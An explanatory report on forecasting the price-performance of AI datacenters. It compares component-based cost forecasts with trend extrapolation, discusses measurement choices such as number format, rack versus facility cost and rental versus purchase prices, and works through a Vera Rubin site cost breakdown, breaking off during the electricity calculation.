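# Forecasting the price-performance of AI datacenters from cost components and from the historical trend

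## What price-performance means and why its future rate matters

An AI datacenter is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Its price-performance is the computing capacity it provides per dollar of cost. Recent generations of chips have given buyers more capacity for their money, and the pace of improvement will help determine how much computing AI developers can afford several years from now. Forecasters estimate that pace either by projecting the cost of each part of a datacenter and adding up the costs, or by extending the past rate of improvement.

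### What an AI datacenter consists of

AI datacenters do their computing on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, especially multiplying large matrices. Most of the money goes to Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Each accelerator shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the numbers that make up an AI model. The amount of HBM therefore limits how large a model a machine can run well.

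Nvidia sells many of its recent accelerators in racks, cabinets that each work as one system. The GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the draw of a typical rack in a non-AI datacenter, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and cooling equipment expels it outdoors. Network switches and cables join the racks so that thousands of accelerators can work on one job. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, usually with diesel generators in reserve.

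The online essay *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* estimates that one gigawatt (GW), roughly the average electricity demand of Seattle, supports about 5,500 of these racks, or 400,000 GPUs. OpenAI's Stargate datacenter in Abilene, Texas, is about that size, and Epoch AI put its cost at $32 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known datacenter in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s (Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2023 and 2024).

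People usually give a datacenter's size in units of power, but the figure is ambiguous unless they say what it covers. Epoch AI distinguishes the power drawn by the GPUs, by whole servers, by all IT equipment including switches, and by the whole facility, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. The cost per gigawatt depends considerably on the measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

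### Capacity, cost and yearly cost

Engineers rate an accelerator in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of arithmetic steps it can do each second at its theoretical best. The rating depends on the number format. A GB200 GPU reaches about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so comparisons hold only within one format. Price-performance is then a simple ratio:

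price-performance = computing capacity (FLOP/s) ÷ cost (dollars)

The cost must be defined as carefully as the capacity. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI prices the chip alone at $26,000 in 2025, or 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar. *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Nesov (2025), puts the cost at about $45,000 per chip, including a share of the servers, network and building. That lowers the figure to 22 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

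Both of those are capital costs, the one-off cost of equipment, buildings and land. Capital cost says nothing about how long the equipment lasts or what it takes to run. Total cost of ownership brings in both, as a yearly figure:

total cost of ownership = sum of (each capital cost × its capital recovery factor) + yearly running costs

The capital recovery factor is the share of a capital cost that the owner charges to each year. For a life of n years and a discount rate r, it equals r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n); five years at 7% gives 0.24. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility, which lasts longer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives May 2026 figures of $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year in running costs for a typical American site with 1 GW of IT power. With the up-front cost spread over the years, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. At the same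 purchase prices, the total would be about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

Press reports often give a cost without specifying what it covers. The *Musings* essay lists four figures that might all describe the same gigawatt of datacenter capacity: $10 billion for the buildings, cooling and power (or for one year's use of the whole datacenter), $30 billion for the computing hardware, $45 billion for all upfront costs, and $60 billion for a five-year contract with a cloud provider.

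### Spending times price-performance

Capacity equals dollars spent multiplied by capacity per dollar. Over any period, therefore:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Growth in compute equals growth in spending times growth in price-performance, with each expressed as a factor. If spending doubles and price-performance rises by 50%, the buyer gets three times the compute. This equation holds by definition as long as all three terms cover the same machines and the same kind of cost, and any two of them can be used to calculate the third.

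*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports growth trends for 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when they started up, between 2019 and early 2025. Their 16-bit performance grew 2.5x a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9x a year in inflation-adjusted dollars, which implies that price-performance grew about 1.3x a year. The cost figures exclude construction and power generation, and they are rough. Pilz and colleagues expect nine in ten to be within a factor of three of the true cost. On these estimates, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance and better price-performance for the other 30%, measured on a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add.

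### If spending stops rising

Nesov's post considers what happens when the larger contribution ends. It starts with the systems used to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 accelerators, with a total of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The frontier systems of 2024 had around 100,000 H100s, or 10^20 FLOP/s. Nesov expected the Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in 2026, or about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55x a year.

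Nesov compared costs only between 2024 and 2026. The cost of a frontier system rose from $4–5 billion to $22–28 billion, or 2.35x a year, while price-performance, with all site costs included, improved 1.42x a year. Multiplying the two gives about 3.3x a year, the growth in compute over those two years. The 3.55x figure covers the longer period from 2022. If costs kept growing at the same rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

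Without that success, spending levels off around 2028 or 2029, so its growth factor drops to 1 and compute grows only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4x a year. This can happen without companies cutting their spending. In the comments, Nesov describes a steady state in which one AI company spends $200 billion on new datacenters every two years, and each round buys more compute than the last only because price-performance has improved.

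On this account, the compute in frontier systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov puts the slowdown at 3.7x by comparing doubling times. Compute doubles in under seven months when it grows 3.55x a year, and in about 25 months when it grows 1.4x a year.

This is a conditional projection from 2025, and its condition has not been met so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about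 3.3x a year, which matches Nesov's figure for 2024 to 2026. This evidence does not establish what will happen in 2029. Longer project times could also slow spending, even without weak revenue. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

Two exchanges under Nesov's post bear on the 1.4x figure. In one, Nesov and a commenter settled on 1.1x a year as a rough average for growth in spending between 2028 and 2045, though Nesov expected a slump in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base, not a gradual rise. That average raises growth in compute to about 1.55x a year and makes the slowdown threefold. In the other, a second commenter pointed out that chipmakers fund research from sales, so flat spending could also slow improvement in price-performance.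 Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be deeper if price-performance stalled, but doubted that spending had been a major driver of chip efficiency in recent years. The objection is fair, since multiplying growth in spending by growth in price-performance does not make the two independent.

### How small differences compound

Once most of the growth has to come from price-performance, a difference of 0.1x in its yearly rate matters a great deal. Published estimates differ by at least that much. Pilz and colleagues' data imply 1.3x, Nesov uses 1.4x, and Epoch AI's latest figure for chips alone is 1.49x.

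| Growth in price-performance per year | Gain after 5 years | Cost in 5 years of capacity that costs $10 billion today | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3.7x | $2.7 billion | 29.0 |
| 1.4x | 5.4x | $1.9 billion | 22.6 |
| 1.5x | 7.6x | $1.3 billion | 18.7 |

After five years, the highest rate gives twice as much compute per dollar as the lowest. Using the highest rate instead of the lowest also moves the second 2,000-fold increase in Nesov's projection from about 2057 to about 2047.

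A large one-off saving can matter less than a small increase in the yearly rate of improvement. Nesov estimated that avoidable profit margins on chips make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, and that removing them all would bring the 2050 date forward by 2.8 years. Raising the yearly rate from 1.4x to 1.5x would bring it forward by almost four years.

An error in the starting level also shifts the forecast by a fixed amount of time. For Abilene, Nesov's figures imply about 44 billion FLOP/s per dollar, while Epoch AI's later estimates for the site, 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s and $32 billion, imply about 62 billion. The gap equals one year of progress at 1.4x per year, however far ahead the forecast extends, whereas an error in the rate grows with the horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about).

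### Two ways to forecast the rate

A component, or bottom-up, forecast starts from a list of a datacenter's costs: accelerators and their memory, the rest of the servers, networking, the building with its cooling and power equipment, electricity, and the suppliers' profit margins. Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site is such a list for the present day. It calculates the number of racks from the site's power, multiplies that by a price per rack, and does the same for land, substations, staff and the rest. A forecaster then projects each item to the target year using evidence about that item, adds up the costs, and divides the computing capacity expected from that year's hardware by the total. The capacity is also a projection, usually from chipmakers' published plans or from past gains per chip.

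Trend extrapolation needs only a series of past price-performance figures. The forecaster plots their logarithms against time, fits a straight line and extends it. If the line gives a yearly growth factor of g, the forecast for h years from now is today's price-performance multiplied by g^h. Epoch AI's 1.49x comes from fitting such a line to quarterly chip sales data from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The method does not separate the causes of improvement, so a gain from better chip design counts the same as one from a thinner profit margin.

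Nesov holds that nobody can reconstruct the trend from its components decades in advance, and that a forecast that far ahead can only be based on the trend. But a commenter on the post used components to forecast to 2045, combining expected gains in computing per unit of chip area with a falling cost per unit of area, and also got about 1.4x a year.

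## Choosing the measure to forecast

Both methods require an exact definition of the quantity to forecast, and that definition can affect the result more than the choice of method does. The forecaster must decide how to rate the hardware's speed, how much of the datacenter to include, whose price to use, and whether to adjust for inflation. For example, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack began shipping in late 2024, and its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack reached volume shipments in the second half of 2026. The newer rack provides either 12% less peak computing per dollar than the older one or almost twice as much, depending on the number format used to rate speed.

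### Peak or delivered speed

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum on the maker's specification sheet. Delivered speed is the output on a real job, such as the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that a rack handles each second. Buyers care about delivered speed, which varies by job even on the same rack because it depends on the software, the design of the AI model and how fast memory and network links can supply data to the chips.

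Nvidia's figures for Vera Rubin vary widely for this reason. Its peak speed in dense 4-bit arithmetic is 3.5 times that of the GB200 rack. Nvidia projects that training a large model would take a quarter as many of the newer GPUs, and advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available model. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia measured up to 30 times the output per megawatt, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token, for AI agents that write software. That comparison is with the GB300, a later Blackwell rack with a higher 4-bit speed than the GB200. All these figures come from Nvidia, which sells the hardware and chose the jobs, and those given as "up to" are best cases.

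Delivered speed also includes software progress. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says Blackwell chips can now generate 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation, Hopper, did a year earlier. Part of that gain could come from a year of software improvements that would have sped up Hopper chips too. A forecaster who projects software progress separately would then count it twice. Peak speed avoids this problem, and chipmakers have published it for every generation, whereas nobody ran today's coding agents on the GPUs of 2016. However, peak speed leaves out memory, which limits many jobs.

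### Number format and sparsity

Some chipmakers give two peak ratings for the same number format. The dense rating counts only the arithmetic the chip performs. The sparse rating assumes that some of the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them, and counts the skipped operations as work done. Few models have zeros in the right pattern, so the dense rating is safer to use.

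These ratings are easy to confuse. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* describes a cost model that the investment research firm Bernstein published in June 2026. The article lists a Vera Rubin rack at 2,520 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s) and a Blackwell rack at 720, both in FP8, the usual 8-bit format.

Nvidia rates the Vera Rubin rack at 2,520 petaFLOP/s for dense training in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The rack's dense FP8 rating is half that, 1,260 petaFLOP/s. Nvidia rates the GB200 rack at 720 petaFLOP/s for both dense 4-bit and sparse 8-bit computation. SemiAnalysis lists 5 petaFLOP/s of dense FP8 for each GB200 GPU, or 360 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 72.

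The FP8 label is therefore wrong for Vera Rubin, but the 3.5x gain is correct in both dense 4-bit arithmetic (2,520 against 720) and dense 8-bit arithmetic (1,260 against 360). Nvidia's Vera Rubin page lists dense FP8 and its GB200 page lists sparse FP8, so comparing the FP8 lines on the two pages understates the gain at 1.75x. Comparing the mislabelled 2,520 with GB200's dense FP8 figure of 360 overstates it at 7x.

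Bernstein's figure of 8,960 exaFLOP/s per gigawatt (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s) is also dense 4-bit performance, although the same article describes it as sparse 16-bit performance. It is 2,520 petaFLOP/s per rack multiplied by the 3,557 racks that Bernstein fits into a gigawatt. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, those racks provide about 1,020 exaFLOP/s.

Calculating the gain per dollar also requires prices. 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) describes an update of the model from October 2026 that puts a GB200 rack at $4.13 million and a Vera Rubin rack at $7.52 million, or 1.82 times as much. Dividing each gain in speed by 1.82 gives the gain per dollar.

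| Peak rating | GB200 rack (petaFLOP/s) | Vera Rubin rack (petaFLOP/s) | Gain in speed | Gain per rack dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 1,440 | 3,600 | 2.5x | 1.37x |
| 4-bit, dense | 720 | 2,520 | 3.5x | 1.92x |
| 8-bit, dense | 360 | 1,260 | 3.5x | 1.92x |
| 16-bit, dense | 180 | 288 | 1.6x | 0.88x |

The like-for-like gain is 1.92x in 8-bit arithmetic. The two racks are not quite two years apart, so this is roughly 1.4x a year, close to the long-run rates in the previous section, though two racks are a small sample. The sparse row also explains a claim Tom's Hardware carried when Vera Rubin was announced, that each GPU has five times the 4-bit inference performance of a GB200. That figure comes from comparing Vera Rubin's sparse 50 petaFLOP/s with the GB200's dense 10. The gain is 2.5x when both figures are sparse.

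Computing per dollar fell in 16-bit arithmetic, and most of the improvement was in shorter formats. Halving the number of bits doubles the speed on the GB200, but on Vera Rubin, going from 16 bits to 8 multiplies it by 4.4.

A 16-bit series has the longest record. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance had risen 36% a year. But a 16-bit series now misses most of the progress that matters to developers who can use fewer bits. A series that always uses the fastest available format gets an extra boost each time a shorter format arrives, but there is little room below 4 bits for more of these boosts.

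Epoch AI compromises by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so that one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. Chips then don't score higher just for using a shorter format, but a chip that is unusually fast in one format still scores higher. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300 gives about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. The gain comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic, where the dense rating rose by half, while Nvidia lists the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds for both racks. The GB300 made up more than half of the spending in the last quarter of Epoch AI's series, so some of the series' recent growth helps buyers only if they use 4-bit numbers.

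Dense 8-bit speed is a reasonable compromise. It captures Vera Rubin's improvement without crediting the GB300 for a speed-up that only 4-bit users get. It is also easy to compare with older records, because for the H100 and GB200 it is twice the dense 16-bit rating. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, doubling the 16-bit rating gives the equivalent under Epoch AI's weighting.

None of these ratings measures memory. The Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, compared with the GB200's 13.4, but 15% less per dollar of rack price. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read that memory, is 2.4 times the GB200's, or 1.3 times per dollar. For a job limited by memory, the gain per dollar is likely to be well below 1.92x.

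### Chip, rack or whole facility

Records of chip prices go back furthest and cover the most products, but chip prices are becoming a less reliable guide to what a buyer pays. In Bernstein's October model, the 72 GPUs, excluding their memory, make up only 53% of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack.

Rack prices include the memory and networking, but racks of different designs are not comparable units. Google's TPU v7 system costs $2.69 million in the same model, about a third of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. But it draws about 80 kilowatts, compared with 220 for Vera Rubin, so a gigawatt holds far more TPU systems. The cost per gigawatt is therefore about the same, at $39.0 billion for the TPUs and $39.5 billion for Vera Rubin.

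A whole-facility measure avoids that problem and comes closest to answering the forecaster's question of how much computing an AI company's spending will buy. It requires more estimation because few owners publish a full breakdown of costs.

The choice of measure makes little difference when comparing Nvidia's GB200 and Vera Rubin racks. Bernstein prices each Vera Rubin GPU at about $55,000 and each GB200 GPU at just under $30,000, which gives a gain of about 1.9x in dense 8-bit speed per dollar spent on GPUs. For the whole facility, Bernstein's figures imply about 113 billion dense 8-bit FLOP/s per dollar with Vera Rubin and 58 billion with GB200, a gain of 1.94x. The two gains are close because the other costs rose about as fast as the price of the GPUs, which may not happen again. Bernstein's June model, which had higher memory prices and counted more storage, gave a gain of 1.79x per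 facility dollar.

### Market price or procurement cost

Epoch AI's chip data appear to show that Google and Amazon get far more performance per dollar than Nvidia's customers do. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The ratio was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300.

Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI uses different kinds of prices for different chips. For Nvidia chips, it uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. For Google and Amazon chips, it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which covers the cost of production plus the partner's margin. This procurement cost excludes Google's and Amazon's own profit and the salaries of their chip designers.

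Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to the company's press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Its production costs were therefore only about a quarter of its revenue. Bernstein's model uses a 70% margin for Nvidia and 55% for Broadcom, Google's main partner on the TPU. At those margins, a chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for about $33,000 from Nvidia and $22,000 from Broadcom. If the GB300 had Broadcom's margin, its price would fall by a third and its score would rise from 2.3 to 3.5, closing about a third of the gap to the TPU v6e.

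Procurement cost is the right figure for estimating how much computing Google can build for itself, but market price is the right one for everyone else. Mixing the two can create false trends. If TPUs take a larger share of sales, the average in Epoch AI's series will rise even if no buyer gets a better deal. Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and adding those sales at market prices would lower the TPU's measured price-performance without any change in the chip.

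### Purchase price or hourly rent

Companies that do not own datacenters rent accelerators by the hour. The rent covers the hardware, electricity, the building and the owner's profit. It changes daily, so it is the most current measure of what computing costs. Rents for Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and for the newer Blackwell chips have both risen. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected Hopper rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

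| Date | Chip | Kind of price | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract | 1.70 |
| About 1 April 2026 | H100 | One-year contract | 2.35 |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | Completed rentals | 2.74 |
| 12–18 October 2026 | H100 | Advertised, median | 3.53 |
| 28 November 2026 | H100 | Implied price | 2.95 |
| Early March 2026 | H200 | Ornn index | 2.03 |
| Late April 2026 | H200 | Ornn index | 3.15 |
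| 28 November 2026 | H200 | Implied price | 6.88 |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | 2.31 |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | 4.95 |
| 28 November 2026 | B200 | Implied price | 9.52 |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis's surveys of more than 100 market participants, summarised in *The Great GPU Shortage* (Nishball, Nanos and colleagues, 2026). Tunguz (2026) gives the spring figures for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, from an index by the data company Ornn. The H200 figures are calculated from the price gap Tunguz reports between the two chips. The November prices are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

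Nvidia's own account is consistent with this. *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that customers were renewing long Hopper leases at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the B300, the GPU in the GB300 rack, had risen more than 60% since its launch.

A forecast should not join rows from different series into one trend, because the series measure different transactions. The two October figures for the H100 come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower figure is an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. It gives large rentals more weight and adjusts extreme prices. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers, whether or not anyone rented at those rates.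 The 29% gap equals about nine months of progress at 1.4x a year.

Contract length also matters, because a spot price is for immediate use and reacts quickly to a shortage, while the price of a one-year contract also depends on what both sides expect the market to do during that year. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* accompanies an index of settled hourly prices, and Ornn publishes prices for future delivery separately. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) also separates spot, one-year and two-year prices, and warns that its weekly implied prices are a separate series.

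Even so, comparisons within a single series show that price-performance in 2026 got worse when measured by rent but improved when measured by the purchase price of new hardware. The H100's contract price rose 38% between October 2025 and April 2026, and because the chip's peak speed is fixed, a dollar of rent bought 28% less computing. On Ornn's index, a dollar of B200 rent bought less than half as much computing in late April as in early March. But over roughly the same year, Nvidia brought out a rack that gives 1.92 times as much computing per purchase dollar as the GB200.

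Rents and the cost of owning GPUs could diverge because the shortage affected rents more than Nvidia's prices. By spring, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. According to Kress, Nvidia charges its customers the same price and schedules deliveries by whether their buildings and financing are ready. Companies that could not get hardware in time had to bid for available rental capacity. In Bernstein's October model, owning and running a GB200 GPU costs about $1.77 an hour. The implied rent for the closely related B200 in November was more than five times that.

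Renters also paid for more than peak speed. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has more memory, and in November its implied rent was 2.3 times as high. Kress said the price of using AI models, measured per token, had fallen almost 60% since May, even as the chips that run them became more expensive to rent.

Rent is the better measure for a company that needs computing next year and has no datacenter of its own. The purchase price is more useful for a forecast several years ahead. A shortage can double rents within weeks, but competition should push them back towards the cost of owning the hardware if supply catches up.

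### Nominal or inflation-adjusted dollars

Nominal dollars are the amounts on invoices. Inflation-adjusted dollars all have the purchasing power of one chosen year. Epoch AI's growth rate for chips, 49% a year in inflation-adjusted 2025 dollars, comes to 45% in nominal dollars. The adjusted rate is higher because, with inflation, a chip whose nominal price stays the same becomes cheaper in adjusted dollars. Over ten years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of 1.3.

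Nominal figures suit budgets and loans, which are fixed in nominal dollars, while inflation-adjusted figures suit comparisons over many years because changes in general inflation do not affect them. Either kind works for calculating growth in compute if spending and price-performance are measured the same way. Multiplying nominal growth in spending by inflation-adjusted growth in price-performance would overstate growth in compute by including inflation.

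Unless otherwise noted, price-performance from here on means **peak dense 8-bit FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted 2026 dollar of whole-facility capital cost, at market purchase prices**.

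## Adding up what an AI datacenter costs today

A component forecast starts from the cost of a datacenter built with current hardware. The calculation has six steps:

1. Add up the parts of one rack.
2. Divide the site's power by the power that each rack needs, overheads included, to get the number of racks.
3. Multiply the rack's cost by the number of racks, then add land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment.
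4. Spread this capital cost over the years the equipment lasts.
5. Add the yearly running costs.
6. Divide the site's computing capacity by its cost.

A forecaster who only wants computing per dollar of capital cost can skip steps 4 and 5. Most of the numbers in the worked example come from Bernstein's October 2026 model of a site full of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, as 东方财富网 describes it.

### The cost of one rack

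According to Nvidia, a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that manage the work. Bernstein estimates the rack's cost from interviews with industry experts, supply-chain surveys and company disclosures. The table shows each item's cost per rack and per gigawatt. The per-gigawatt figures use the rack count worked out below.

| Item | $ million per rack | $ billion per gigawatt | Share of site cost |
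|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, without memory | 3.96 | 14.1 | 36% |
| HBM | 0.70 | 2.5 | 6% |
| Other memory (DRAM) | 0.89 | 3.2 | 8% |
| Flash storage | 0.22 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Networking | 1.17 | 4.2 | 11% |
| Cooling inside the rack | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1% |
| CPUs, power supplies and other parts | 0.48 | 1.7 | 4% |
| **All racks** | **7.52** | **26.8** | **68%** |
| Land and buildings | | 4.5 | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | | 3.2 | 8% |
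| Cooling plant | | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical systems | | 3.2 | 8% |
| **Whole site** | | **39.5** | **100%** |

Most of these costs are a quantity times a price. The GPU cost is for 72 chips at $55,000 each. The HBM cost is for 20.7 terabytes at $30.60 per gigabyte, plus a 10% surcharge that Bernstein expects Nvidia to add. Networking includes $0.59 million for the links that make the 72 GPUs work as one machine, $0.50 million for the links between racks, and $0.08 million for the connection to the outside. The row for CPUs and other parts is the total minus all the other rows.

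Profit margins don't have a separate row because each price includes them. Bernstein assumes a 70% gross margin for Nvidia, which would make Nvidia's gross profit on the GPUs about $9.9 billion per gigawatt, or a quarter of the site's cost.

Morgan Stanley estimates that the same rack costs $7.8 million, with memory making up about 25%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Bernstein's memory and storage items come to 24%. The agreement between the two estimates is only limited evidence that they are right, because both banks use $55,000 per GPU, and GPUs make up more than half of the total.

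Actual orders provide a better check, though only for the older GB300 rack. Morgan Stanley prices that rack at about $4 million. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the hardware at about $5 million, based on an August 2026 review of recent purchase orders, and also cites press reports of $6–6.5 million. A 25% error in the price of a Vera Rubin rack would change the cost of the whole site by 17%. Changes in memory prices can cause errors that large within months. Bernstein, for example, priced the Vera Rubin rack at $9.1 million in June.

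### How many racks a gigawatt supports

A Vera Rubin rack draws 220 kilowatts. A gigawatt site cannot use all of its power for these racks, because some goes to cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Bernstein uses a PUE of 1.15, which leaves 870 megawatts for computing equipment, and assumes that the racks take 90% of that. The other 10% goes to equipment such as separate switches and storage.

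racks per gigawatt = 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.15 × 0.9 ÷ 220 kW = 3,557

These racks cost about $26.8 billion at $7.52 million each. The facility adds $12.7 billion, bringing the total to $39.5 billion. This total excludes storage systems outside the racks, so a site that needs many of them will cost more.

The PUE of 1.15 may be too low, because PUE is usually an average over a year, while a site's electrical supply has to meet demand on the hottest day, when cooling takes the most power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners. With a peak PUE of 1.4, and Epoch AI's slightly higher allowance for equipment outside the racks, only about 2,850 Vera Rubin racks would fit.

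If the facility still cost $12.7 billion, the site would then cost $34.1 billion instead of $39.5 billion. It would also have 20% less computing capacity, so its computing per dollar would be 7% lower. Cost per gigawatt is therefore a poor guide to value on its own.

### Other accelerators

Bernstein applied the same method to the GB200 and to three systems from other companies. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, sells the Helios rack. Google's TPU v7 system holds 64 chips. OpenAI designed Jalapeno to run models rather than train them, and each system fills two cabinets. The power and number of systems for Helios, Jalapeno and the GB200 follow from Bernstein's other figures.

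| | Vera Rubin | Helios | TPU v7 | Jalapeno | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per system | 72 | 72 | 64 | 128 | 72 |
| Accelerators without HBM ($ million) | 3.96 | 2.52 | 1.41 | 2.03 | about 2.1 |
| HBM ($ million) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.85 | – |
| Networking ($ million) | 1.17 | 1.47 | 0.54 | 0.81 | – |
| Everything else ($ million) | 1.69 | 2.39 | 0.47 | 1.34 | – |
| **Cost per system ($ million)** | **7.52** | **7.33** | **2.69** | **5.03** | **4.13** |
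| Power per system (kW) | 220 | 250 | 80 | 180 | 132 |
| Systems per gigawatt | 3,557 | 3,130 | 9,783 | 4,350 | 5,930 |
| **Site cost per gigawatt ($ billion)** | **39.5** | **35.7** | **39.0** | **34.6** | **36.5** |
| HBM per gigawatt (petabytes) | 74 | 97 | 120 | 120 | 79 |

The cost of a system varies almost threefold, but the cost per gigawatt varies by only 14%, because the cheaper systems mostly draw less power.

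The price of the accelerator can be a misleading guide to the cost of a rack. Each GPU in AMD's Helios rack costs $20,000 less than Nvidia's, which saves $1.44 million per rack. Extra memory, storage and networking offset most of that saving, so the finished rack is only $0.19 million cheaper. Helios costs less per gigawatt mainly because each rack draws more power, so fewer racks fit in a gigawatt.

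OpenAI saves more on networking. It connects more chips directly to one another and keeps more data in their memory, which reduces the need for a separate network between systems. Networking costs about $3.5 billion per gigawatt for Jalapeno, compared with $4.2 billion for Vera Rubin and $5.3 billion for the TPU.

A gigawatt of each system provides a different amount of computing, so these costs do not show which is the best value. Vera Rubin has the highest site cost per terabyte of HBM of the five. A million dollars of site cost buys 1.9 terabytes with Vera Rubin, 3.1 with the TPU and 3.5 with Jalapeno, though Vera Rubin's HBM4 is newer than the TPU's HBM3E. The figures for Google and OpenAI are less certain because neither company discloses as much as Nvidia. Bernstein probably overstates the cost of AMD's Helios, because it assumed the largest possible amount of flash storage.

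### From capital cost to yearly cost

A datacenter's racks wear out or become obsolete long before its buildings do, so racks and buildings need separate capital recovery factors. The formula for these factors comes from valuing future payments in today's money.

Suppose an owner pays K for equipment that lasts n years, and the discount rate is r. A payment of A that arrives t years from now is worth A ÷ (1 + r)^t today. The equipment pays for itself if n equal yearly payments are together worth K:

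K = A ÷ (1 + r) + A ÷ (1 + r)² + … + A ÷ (1 + r)^n = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

Rearranging for A ÷ K, the yearly payment as a share of the original cost, gives the capital recovery factor, r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

At a discount rate of 8%, the factor for five years is 0.25. Dividing the cost evenly over five years would give 0.20, and the extra 0.05 is the cost of tying up money in the equipment.

Epoch AI multiplies upfront cost by 0.24 for computing equipment and 0.13 for the facility to get a yearly cost. For Bernstein's Vera Rubin site, these factors give $6.4 billion a year for the racks and $1.7 billion a year for the facility.

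Electricity comes next. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a yearly average PUE of 1.14, and equipment that draws 71% of its maximum power on average. Bernstein's gigawatt of facility power leaves 0.87 million kilowatts for computing equipment, so the yearly bill is:

870,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $0.5 billion

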